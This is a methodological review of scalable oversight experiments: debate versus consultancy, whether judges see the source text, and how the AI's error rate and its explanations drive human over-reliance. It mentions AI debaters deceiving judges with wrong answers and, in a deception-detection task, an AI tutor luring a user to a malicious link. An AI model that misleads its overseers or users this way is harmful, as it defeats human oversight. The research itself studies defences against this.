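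For an open search, evaluators should describe the fault in their own words. The researchers should decide beforehand how close a description must be to count as correct and how many guesses each person gets. "Flowerpot" counted as correct for a potted plant, for example, and AuditBench's agents had ten tries. Allowing more guesses would favor techniques that suggest many plausible faults over those that suggest only one.

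## Giving judges of a debate access to the source material

Experimenters testing debate must decide whether the judge may read the material being debated. In the standard experiment, as in the one by Michael and colleagues, only the debaters can read it. The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and most experimenters use its science fiction stories, which are about 5,000 words long. They keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer for the two sides to defend.

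Hiding the story from the judge favors debate in two ways. First, a judge who hasn't read the story can do little better than guess, so any genuine quotation helps, and the measured benefit of debate includes supplying evidence as well as testing arguments. Second, debate supplies evidence more reliably than consultancy. If one sentence in the story settles the question, a consultant defending the wrong answer will leave it out, but an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to quote it. A judge who can read the story might find that sentence without help, and then debate is useful only if it helps the judge reason about the evidence.

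### Short debates with the story on the screen

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 judges recruited on Mechanical Turk 90 seconds per question with the whole story on the screen. At 240 words a minute, a judge could read about 7% of the story in that time. They hired 14 freelance writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three snippets from the story as evidence. Judges could click on a snippet to jump to its place in the text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each arm, split by which group of earlier readers had found the wrong answer tempting.

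| Wrong answer tempted | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Careful readers only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

In every row, judges did best with snippets and no arguments. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points, and the researchers concluded that the arguments didn't help. But judges with snippets and arguments still did 1 to 5 points better than judges with the story alone. Selecting evidence is part of what debaters do, so these debates look slightly useful when compared with giving judges only the story, but useless when compared with giving them snippets without arguments.

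The result may have been poor because the writers never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They also raised the time limit to five minutes and kept only the better half of their 32 human judges. After the counter-arguments, judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and snippets.

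Judges in this experiment could also abstain, and the small disadvantage of the arguments depended on the payoffs. When abstaining was the better choice only for judges who were less than 60% sure, those with arguments gave 3.5 right answers for every wrong one, and those without gave 4.3. At a 75% threshold, the ratio was 4.9 with or without arguments.

### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from their human judges but also changed much else. Their judges could question the debaters and prolong the debate as long as they thought worthwhile. The researchers compared debate with consultancy and didn't test showing judges quotations without arguments, which had worked best in Parrish's experiments. The difference between the two teams' results therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the story.

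In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the story from the judges but had AI models do all the arguing. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds, with at most 900 words in total. The human results come from 953 judgments by 21 trained judges. The table shows accuracy in percent for both studies.

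| Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael) | People | 84 | 74 | – |
| GPT-4 (Michael) | People | 78 | 80 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan) | People | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan) | AI model | 76 | 54 | 48 |

Debate's lead with human debaters was significant (p = 0.04), but its small deficit with GPT-4 was not. The difference between these two gaps is about 1.4 standard errors if the judgments are treated as independent, so the data don't firmly establish that debate works better with human debaters.

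However, GPT-4 was probably bad at both debating and consulting. In debates it quoted about 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for people, and about a third of what it quoted was repetition. As a consultant it was poor at deceiving judges, which makes consultancy look safe. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a human consultant did.

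Khan and colleagues found the same dependence on skill with AI judges. As they selected more persuasive arguments, the judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy. Their human judges scored 10 points higher with debate than with consultancy, and the difference was significant whether or not judges could ask questions during the exchange. With debate, the human judges came close to the 89% that an earlier study measured for people who could read the stories. Khan's questions were less ambiguous, though, so people who could read the stories would probably have scored higher on them.

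Khan and colleagues also tested how much of debate's success came from quotations. They used software to mark each quotation that matched the story exactly, and told the judge to trust only those. With an AI judge, accuracy was lowest when debaters could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. Parrish's human judges, who could see the story, had also done best with quotations alone. In both settings, much of the benefit came from finding the right passage.

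These experiments used human debaters or models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest as measures of how well AI systems argue. They still show how hiding the story from the judges affects the results.

### Tasks with nothing to hide

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, asked whether debate keeps its advantage when the judge can see everything the debaters see. They used nine sets of two-choice questions. All the judges were AI models, and Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 generated all the arguments. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five others, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, had no article. The last set had questions about images, which the judge could also see.

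Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, though for the images the paper's main text and appendix disagree about whether the lead was significant. The comparison with judges who answered directly, without help, was less favorable:

| Judge | Debate against answering directly, article hidden | Debate against answering directly, no article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
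| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

For Gemini Pro 1.5, the ranking reversed between the two types of task. That judge was the same model as the debaters, so without a hidden article, their arguments contained nothing it couldn't have produced itself. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but not too weak. With those two judges, debate helped little or not at all when there was no hidden article. The tasks with and without articles covered different subjects, so the missing article may not be the only cause of the difference.

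On the tasks with articles, the researchers also let some judges read the article and answer directly. Every judge model, even the weakest, did best this way, so reading the article beat reading a debate about it. No judge had both the article and a debate, so the result does not show whether a debate would help someone who also has the article. Parrish's experiments addressed that question with people.

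### Who chooses the answer to defend

In the consultancies described so far, the experimenters assigned the answer. In open consultancy, the AI defends the answer it selects as correct. Kenton and colleagues compared this with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it selects and the other argues against it. The model's selected answer was correct on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of those with no article and 71% of those about images.

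This change eliminated debate's lead in overall accuracy. When AI judges couldn't see the articles, they were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with consultancy.

The researchers got this result by reusing the assigned consultancies, keeping only those in which the consultant was defending the answer it would have chosen. The debates needed no filtering, because each already had one debater on the preferred side. The ranking changed because the filtering removed most of consultancy's hardest cases, much as the rankings in the fraud studies changed with the share of fraudulent orders.

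The earlier fraud-rate calculation also applies here, with the share of cases in which the consultant is right replacing the share of fraudulent orders. Michael's human judges were correct in about 60% of cases when the consultant defended the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% when the consultant was right, assuming equal numbers of each. At those rates, consultancy would match human debate's 84% if the consultant were right about 86% of the time. At 88%, the figure for Kenton's AI on hidden articles, consultancy would reach 84.6%. Debate's ten-point lead among human judges could therefore disappear if the consultant chose its own side.

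This is only a rough estimate, because judges would behave differently if they knew the consultant was usually right. The questions a consultant gets wrong when it chooses its own answer are also likely to be harder. Kenton's AI judges did worse against a consultant that had chosen the wrong answer than against one that had been assigned it.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which errors judges make. If an AI gets 88 of 100 answers right, then with the same figures, judges using consultancy would accept about 5 of the 12 wrong answers and reject about 11 of the 88 right ones. If debate judges make errors at the same rate on right and wrong answers, they would accept about 2 wrong answers and reject about 14 right ones. Kenton's AI judges showed the same pattern, doing slightly better with open consultancy when the AI had chosen correctly but much better with open debate when it had chosen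 wrongly. This difference matters if the judgments will be used to train the AI, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the AI to repeat it.

Michael and colleagues meant assigned consultancy as a worst case, and it also stops judges from scoring well by trusting the consultant. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the evidence that people and AI models judge less accurately with consultancy comes from experiments that assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which cites a published critique of assigned consultancy, gave its human participants open consultancy, either alone or with an additional intervention.

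A different way to strengthen the baseline is to let the judge hear both sides without letting them respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this double consultancy and tests it with an AI judge:

| Questions | Single consultancy (%) | Double consultancy (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Hard | 56.7 | 62.0 | 65.7 |

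Debate led single consultancy by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, just hearing a second side accounted for 8.7 of those points. On hard questions, it accounted for 5.3, and the exchange between debaters accounted for the other 3.7.

### When the judge sees the task and the answer

More recent work hides no text from the judge and uses an open baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on 976 competitive programming problems and on the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a visual rule from a few examples. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. The same model then acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy arm, the proposer defended its solution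 with no critic.

Unlike in the debates above, the critic here could agree with the proposer, so it worked more like a second opinion than an opponent.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines precision P (the share of those verdicts that are right) with recall R (the share of such solutions that the judge identifies):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

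Macro-F1 is the average of the two. The table shows how much it rose from consultancy to debate, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy → debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 → 91 |
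| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67 → 53 |

Debate therefore helped in three of the five pairings. Elasky and colleagues conclude that it helps when the critic has a "usable advantage", meaning that the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges checked less once they had a critic to read. The debaters could solve more problems than the judge in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

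Macro-F1 can exaggerate debate's benefit because it gives lower scores to judges who mostly give the same verdict. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who says "correct" at random 90% of the time scores about 0.40 and one who flips a coin scores 0.50, though neither can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Consultancy does make judges too agreeable, so some of the gain could have come from this effect, but not all of it. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions with debate, while rejecting about as many correct ones as without it. Judges who had merely become more suspicious would have rejected more of both.

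The size of the gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because the consultancy judges improved while the debate judges stayed about the same. Debate still led for that pair, but the gpt-oss pair showed no significant gain with either prompt.

The proposed condition needs testing on new models because Elasky and colleagues identified it from the same five pairings it explains. Neither part of the condition held in the two pairings where debate failed, so the data can't show whether debate would fail if only one part were missing. Each judge came from the same developer as its debaters and may have shared their blind spots. The study measured single verdicts, without training any model on them, and computer programs could check all the answers. It remains unknown whether a critic would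 help as much with a research plan or an essay.

Judges who saw only the opening statements did as well as those who saw the full exchange with rebuttals, and in the successful pairings they gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton's AI judges did about as well after one round as after three. This evidence comes from AI judges, and people may need the later rounds more. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the debates human judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

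### People judging without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues tested human judges without giving the debaters any private material. Claude Opus 4.5 argued from its own knowledge about specialist claims in ten areas of science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. The judges were English speakers recruited online, not experts in these subjects, and each judged a single debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose significantly with debate and did not rise with assigned consultancy.

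That is encouraging for debate without a hidden text, but the final accuracies are less impressive than the improvement. The published percentages imply 92 judges in the debate arm and 80 in the consultancy arm. The 9-point gap in final accuracy is about 1.2 standard errors, so chance alone could produce it. Debate's final accuracy of 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above guessing. The debate judges started below 50%, partly because the researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic.

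AI judges in the same project gained less, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell with consultancy as well as with debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges' training data probably included most of the facts. Sonnet 4 started at about 85% accuracy, which left little room for improvement, whereas an AI judge that can't read the story under debate starts near 50%. Accuracy fell most for the small open models, possibly because they were too weak to evaluate the arguments. Kenton's results also suggest that a judge's ability can be too close to the debaters' or too far below it, though neither team varied only that gap.

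### Which setting resembles overseeing a more capable AI

Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the story from judges better simulates overseeing an advanced AI, because people may have no practical way to learn what the AI knows. Parrish's judges could skim the story and may have learned more from it than from the debaters, which would have left them little reason to listen to the debaters. Human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so debate might still work when the source is much too long for anyone to read.

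Kenton and colleagues consider it artificial to hide the story from judges. They expect future AI systems to surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge, and hiding the story tests only a gap in knowledge. They also doubt that overseers will have a tool that certifies quotations. AI judges did no better with extra rounds of debate on these stories, which suggests that they could decide from the opening statements. If so, the experiment hardly tests whether debaters can expose each other's errors. The theoretical case for debate depends on that ability, since it assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

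Khan and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They note that their debaters differed from the judges only in access to information, and that a dishonest debater could invent a different plot if the judge couldn't verify quotations. A model may also know things it can't cite. Even so, they expect useful debates to rest on evidence the judge can check, such as trusted publications or simulator output, and they see verified quotations as one example of such evidence.

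Experiments that show the judge everything test reasoning only if the debaters reason much better than the judge, and with AI models that gap is often small. Experimenters also need to know the answers in advance to score the judges, which favors school-style questions and programming problems over the open-ended work that people will find hardest to oversee.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the overseer will lack facts or understanding. Someone checking an AI's summary of 10,000 internal documents lacks facts, and a debater who quotes the right page can supply them. Someone reviewing a complicated program that an AI wrote may see every line and still not understand it. A quotation won't help them much, but a critic might help by giving an input that makes the program fail. The hidden story resembles the first case, and Elasky's programming problems resemble the second.

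Many overseers will be able to open any document but have time to read only a few. Among the studies here, Parrish's come closest to that situation, though their debates were short and their judges couldn't ask questions. None of these studies combined a long, interactive debate with a few minutes to consult the source.

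## Setting how often the AI is wrong and what evaluators are told about it

Anyone testing a technique that shows people an AI's answer or reasoning has to decide how often the AI will be wrong. Persuasive help tends to score well when the AI is right and badly when it is wrong, so its average score depends on how often the AI is wrong. Testers also have to tell evaluators something about the AI's reliability, even if only that it makes mistakes, and this may affect how readily evaluators accept its answers.

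### The error rate at which two techniques tie

Let p be the share of cases on which the AI is right. If evaluators using a technique judge R percent of those cases correctly, and W percent of the cases on which the AI is wrong, then

accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × W.

Suppose technique 1 is better when the AI is wrong and technique 2 is better when it is right. They tie when

p × (R₂ − R₁) = (1 − p) × (W₁ − W₂).

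Solving for p gives the crossover point:

p* = (W₁ − W₂) ÷ [(W₁ − W₂) + (R₂ − R₁)].

Technique 1 ranks first when the error rate p is below p*, and technique 2 ranks first when it is above. If one technique is better on both kinds of case, it ranks first at every error rate, and a different rate can change only the size of its lead. The same arithmetic applies to the fraud studies, with the fraud rate in place of p.

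In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw only search results and evidence scored 79.3% when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. Raters with the full display, which added the AI's reasoning and verdicts, scored 86% when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 69.8% and the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so

0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × W = 69.8,

which makes W about 45%. The full display therefore leads by 6.7 points when the AI is right and trails by about 19 when it is wrong:

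p* = 19 ÷ (19 + 6.7) ≈ 0.74.

The next table applies the formula at four values of p. It includes unaided raters, who scored 71.3% and 61.5% on the two kinds of sentence, and an imaginary rater who accepts every verdict. Bold marks the best accuracy in each row.

| AI is right on | Unaided | Evidence only | Full display | Accepting every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65.4 | **70.1** | 61.4 | 40.0 |
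| 60.5% (as run) | 67.4 | **73.3** | 69.8 | 60.5 |
| 75% | 68.9 | 75.5 | **75.8** | 75.0 |
| 87.7% | 70.1 | 77.4 | 81.0 | **87.7** |

Evidence beats no help in every row because its users scored higher on both kinds of sentence. The full display beats no help once the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, but it is the best of the four options only between 74% and 76%. Above that, raters would be more accurate if they accepted every verdict unread. On these figures, if accuracy is all that matters, an AI reliable enough to make the full display the best option is almost reliable enough to use without a rater.

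The crossover point is a rough estimate. With about 72 raters per arm, the 6.7-point lead could easily be off by several points. If the true lead were 4 points, the two displays would tie at 83% AI accuracy, and if it were 10 points, at 66%. The overall difference between evidence and the full display, 73.3% against 69.8%, was not statistically significant. The ranking seems to reverse depending on whether the AI is correct, but the experiment establishes the full display's harm on wrong verdicts much more firmly than the exact point where the two displays tie.

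### Ten ways of showing the same fact-check

Raters in nine of the ten arms saw some part of the same assistant's output. Those who saw its evidence or reasoning also saw the search results. The table gives accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences and marks whether raters did significantly better or worse than unaided raters on each kind of sentence.

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy (%) | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
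|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3 | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Evidence | 73.3 | Better (79.3%) | No clear difference (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Slightly above 67.3 | Better | No clear difference |
| Evidence, reasoning, confidence | Slightly above 67.3 | Better | No clear difference |
| Overall verdict | Slightly above 67.3 | Better | No clear difference |
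| Overall verdict, confidence | Slightly above 67.3 | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts | 69.8 | Better (86%) | Worse (about 45%) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts, confidence | Slightly above 67.3 | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Raters over-relied on the assistant in the three arms that showed a verdict with reasoning or a confidence score. The harm from a verdict alone fell just short of significance, but it may have been nearly as large as the harm from a verdict with a confidence score. Opposing outputs neither helped nor hurt raters much. Raters in that arm had about twice as much text to read as anyone else and may have ignored it.

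Raters in all nine assisted arms were told that the AI could be wrong. The instructions described the assistant as still learning and asked raters to be critical, and a warning appeared above its output. In some arms, raters also saw the probability that each verdict was right, which on these sentences was never above 62% and was labeled as low confidence. This information did not prevent over-reliance. Raters who saw the probability alongside the full display still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

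Paying raters for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance either. In a side experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters improved from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters with the full display relied on the AI too much, as before. The overall lead of evidence over no help shrank from 6.0 points to 3.5 and was no longer significant. The bonus therefore reduced the lead without changing the order, though the researchers ran the assisted arms with the bonus a week after the others.

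The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences given to raters, against 87.7% of all 1,918, because raters got only the ones it was least sure about. Jain and colleagues accepted its verdict wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and passed the remaining 15% to raters. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3% using unaided raters' most common answer for each sentence, and to 91.3% with raters who saw evidence, although some of the latter had earlier practice. Sending people only the doubtful cases makes the AI look much less reliable to them than it is in general, which favors showing evidence over showing verdicts. The researchers therefore advise against testing a display separately from the rule that decides which cases people will see.

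### When the scores themselves change

The crossover formula treats R and W as fixed, but people may behave differently once the AI's error rate changes. If raters using the full display notice that the AI is rarely wrong and begin accepting its verdict without checking on half of the sentences, R rises from 86 to 93 and W falls from 45 to 22.5. The full display then ties with evidence when the AI is right 75% of the time, up from 74%, but the gap on either side of the tie roughly doubles. When the AI is right 60% of the time, the full display trails evidence by 8.4 points instead of 3.6.

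If raters instead come to distrust the assistant and judge half of the sentences as if they had no help, R falls to 78.7 and W rises to 53.3. Evidence is then better on both kinds of sentence, so the full display is not ahead at any error rate. Both scenarios are invented, but they show why a crossover calculated from one experiment may not hold in the next.

Changing the error rate usually means changing the cases too. Unaided people also scored about ten points lower on the sentences the AI got wrong. Adding easy sentences to make the AI look more reliable will therefore raise everyone's scores, perhaps unequally. Jain and colleagues report that some other displays overtook evidence at higher levels of AI confidence, in the direction the formula predicts. However, using different displays at different confidence levels did not improve on using one.

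In a third wave of the experiment, raters checked all 1,918 sentences with no help, with evidence, or with the full display, with or without confidence scores. Everyone who had taken part before could take part again. On the same 280 low-confidence sentences, unaided raters now scored 74.1%, up from 67.3%, and evidence no longer gave a significant benefit. Raters who saw the full display with confidence scores got 70.0% right, significantly fewer than unaided raters (p = 0.004). In the second wave, raters with this display had scored slightly higher than unaided raters.

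The six-point lead for evidence shrank to roughly nothing. The full display with confidence scores went from slightly helpful to harmful, but only the harm is well supported, because the earlier advantage was not significant.

Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, which had made raters good enough on their own that the assistant could help them little and could still mislead them. That is plausible, but the third wave differed in other ways. The people who returned may have been better raters to begin with, and some took part in several arms, so unaided raters could have learned from the assistant earlier. The AI also looked more reliable, because third-wave raters saw all the sentences, while second-wave raters saw only the 611 on which its confidence was 0.75 or lower. Having watched the AI get most sentences right, third-wave raters may have trusted it too much on the hard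 ones. If so, the harm came partly from the change in error rate.

Over the full set of sentences, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, assisted raters in the third wave still did better than unaided ones. Assistance failed to help or did harm where the AI was right 60.5% of the time.

### Telling people that the AI is right most of the time

The two studies in *Confirmation bias* fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. Each question had two possible answers. The subjects were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), chosen so that most participants would know little about them.

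In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after chatting with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The model's answers, recorded beforehand, were right on three of the four. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the chat, still significantly below the 75% people would have scored by accepting the model's recorded answers.

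Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's recorded answer was wrong, or 37.5%. Given their overall accuracy of 71%, they must have been right on about 82% of the rest. For every 100 questions, they therefore corrected about 9 of the model's errors and rejected about 13 of its right answers. Some of the corrections took little scrutiny, since in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to supporting the right answer during the chat. In 40 of the 72, participants noticed contradictions in its responses or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

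Reading both arguments first made people less inclined to follow the model. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that was not significant. They did significantly better where the model was wrong and not clearly worse where it was right. If the whole 4-point difference came from the wrong answers, which were a quarter of the total, the gap on those answers was about 16 points. With a model that was wrong half the time, the same gap would produce an 8-point lead. Only the size of the lead would change, not the ranking, because the arguments never put people behind. The researchers had not planned the comparison on wrong answers in advance, so it needs repeating.

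Ranking the two groups by calibration, meaning how well people's stated probabilities matched the truth, reverses the order, with the group without the arguments doing significantly better. They had mostly deferred to the model and were confident in its answers, which helped their calibration because the model was right three times out of four. With a less reliable model, the same confidence would have hurt it.

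In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning first. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to research when checking its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it.

| | GPT-4's answer only (%) | With research guidance (%) |
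|---|---|---|
| First wave, 67 people | 74 | 72 (p = 0.027) |
| Second wave, 39 people | 74 | 75 (not significant) |

Guidance did significant harm in the first wave but none in the second, after the researchers added a $15 bonus for the most correct answers and changed the instructions. The order of the two averages flipped, but the second-wave difference was one point in a small group, so this is not evidence of a reversal. Subject experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested research questions likely to help, which may explain why following them was not worth the time.

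Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI output and scored 73%, about the same as everyone else. Their scores were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 12 points against 4 to 6 for the others, and two of the ten beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The others' scores bunched tightly around 74%, as one would expect if most of them ended up following an AI that was right 75% of the time. If so, the tie between the groups depends on the AI's accuracy. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, the scores of those who followed it would drop toward 60%, while the ten who worked without it would stay at 73%. The researchers recruited the ten separately, without random assignment, so this comparison is only suggestive.

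People also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* attributes this to people favoring evidence that fits what they have just read. The web may instead have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how people's confidence changed on those questions when they had not seen GPT-4's answer.

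Everyone in both studies received the same message about the AI's reliability, so neither study can show what effect the message had. Measuring that effect would require telling some people that the AI is right 75% of the time and others that it is right 50% of the time, then having both groups judge the same answers.

### Deferring only when one doesn't know

These results are less hopeful than those of the earlier *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), which found that people chatting with an AI model outperformed both the model and unaided people on difficult questions. Participants credited strategies like cross-examining the model, but *Confirmation bias* reanalyzed the data and casts some doubt on that explanation. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, participants were significantly less likely to be right if they had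 exchanged more than one message with the model. The same was true in a replication.

This fits a strategy of answering the questions one knows and deferring on the others. If a person knows a share k of the answers, and the model is right on a share q of both the known and unknown questions, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × q,

which exceeds the model's own accuracy by k × (1 − q). Someone who knows 20% of the answers gains 6 points over a model that is right 70% of the time, but only 1 point over one that is right 95% of the time. People could get this benefit without being able to tell good arguments from bad, and it would fade as models improved.

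The reanalysis can't prove that people followed this strategy. They probably talked longer about the questions they found hardest, which would also link long conversations to wrong answers. The pattern doesn't explain why assisted people also beat the model on QuALITY, the story questions used in many debate experiments.

### Two candidate answers or a list of subtasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of assistance on questions from several fields. In top-2 assistance, people saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. In subtask delegation, the model split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and answered each one. People had to answer the subtasks on which the model's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and could correct its answers to the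 rest. The model then assembled a final answer.

The researchers used only questions on which the model had low confidence, and it answered 46 of the 122 questions in the final test correctly. The table shows the average accuracy of individual responses.

| | Number of questions | Unaided (%) | Top-2 (%) | Delegation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 46 | 43.5 | 60.9 | 35.8 |
| AI wrong | 76 | 19.3 | 24.6 | 20.5 |
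| All | 122 | 28.4 | 38.3 | 26.3 |

Top-2 assistance leads in every row, by 25 points when the AI was right and by 4 points, which is not statistically significant, when it was wrong. By the formula, a different error rate would therefore change the size of the lead but not the ranking.

Xu and colleagues take the small gain on wrong answers as a sign of over-reliance. When the model's main answer was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time and were right in 22.0% of those cases, compared with 28.9% when they rejected the suggestions. But people with top-2 assistance did no worse on these questions than unaided people. The suggestions failed to help much, which is a milder problem than in Jain's study, where raters did do worse. People may also have rejected suggestions more often on questions they understood better, which would make rejecting look more effective than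 it was.

The order does change from one kind of question to another:

| Questions | Number | Unaided (%) | Top-2 (%) | Delegation (%) | AI alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 49.2 | 30.0 |
| Long stories | 16 | 35.4 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 20.3 | 26.8 | 22.8 | 26.1 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 36.1 | 44.4 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| Expert exam questions | 11 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
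| Detecting deception | 17 | 51.0 | 68.6 | 0.0 | 82.4 |

Delegation did best on the factual questions, many of which required several separate lookups that people could do one at a time. It failed on every deception question, where the task was to read a conversation or a record of an AI's actions and say whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten subtasks about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

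The ranking reverses between deception and facts, but the evidence is stronger for top-2's lead on deception, which is far too large to be chance. That lead could still vanish if someone rewrote the instructions for splitting up the question. Delegation's lead on facts is tentative. Going by the most common answer to each question, delegation got 11 of the 20 right and top-2 got 6. The science row may also overstate top-2's accuracy, since the right answer was always the first option and people tended to pick the first option.

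The deception questions also account for most of top-2 assistance's overall lead over delegation. Without them, accuracy would have been 33.3% with top-2 assistance and 30.6% with delegation, a lead of under 3 points instead of 12. The apparent effect of the AI's correctness was largely an effect of the kind of question, because 14 of the 46 questions the AI answered correctly were about deception. Excluding those 14 raises delegation's accuracy on the questions the AI got right from 35.8% to about 52%, and top-2's lead there falls from 25 points to between zero and nine.

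### Evidence, explanations and a certainty score

In the fact-checking experiment by Jain's team, some raters saw evidence without a verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave all 208 participants the AI's verdict, a certainty score and access to two evidence documents, and varied the explanation. One group read an explanation of the verdict, a second read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and score. For each of eight claims, participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong on half of the claims.

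If using a right verdict and declining a wrong one both count as good decisions, the results are as follows.

| Explanation | Used a right verdict (%) | Used a wrong verdict (%) | Good decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the AI's uncertainty | 71.4 | 32.1 | 69.6 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1 | 39.5 | 68.3 |
| None | 72.8 | 35.5 | 68.7 |

Under the crossover formula, the two kinds of explanation would tie at p = 61%, with uncertainty explanations better below that and verdict explanations better above it. But Warren and colleagues found no significant effect of explanation type on how often people used the verdict, and no sign that the effect depended on whether the verdict was right. The formula produces a crossover from almost any two noisy sets of scores, so this one is no reason to expect a reversal.

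Participants used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty score was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below. The researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. Participants had no way to know that the score couldn't help them spot errors. With a well-calibrated AI, relying more on high-certainty verdicts would have helped them.

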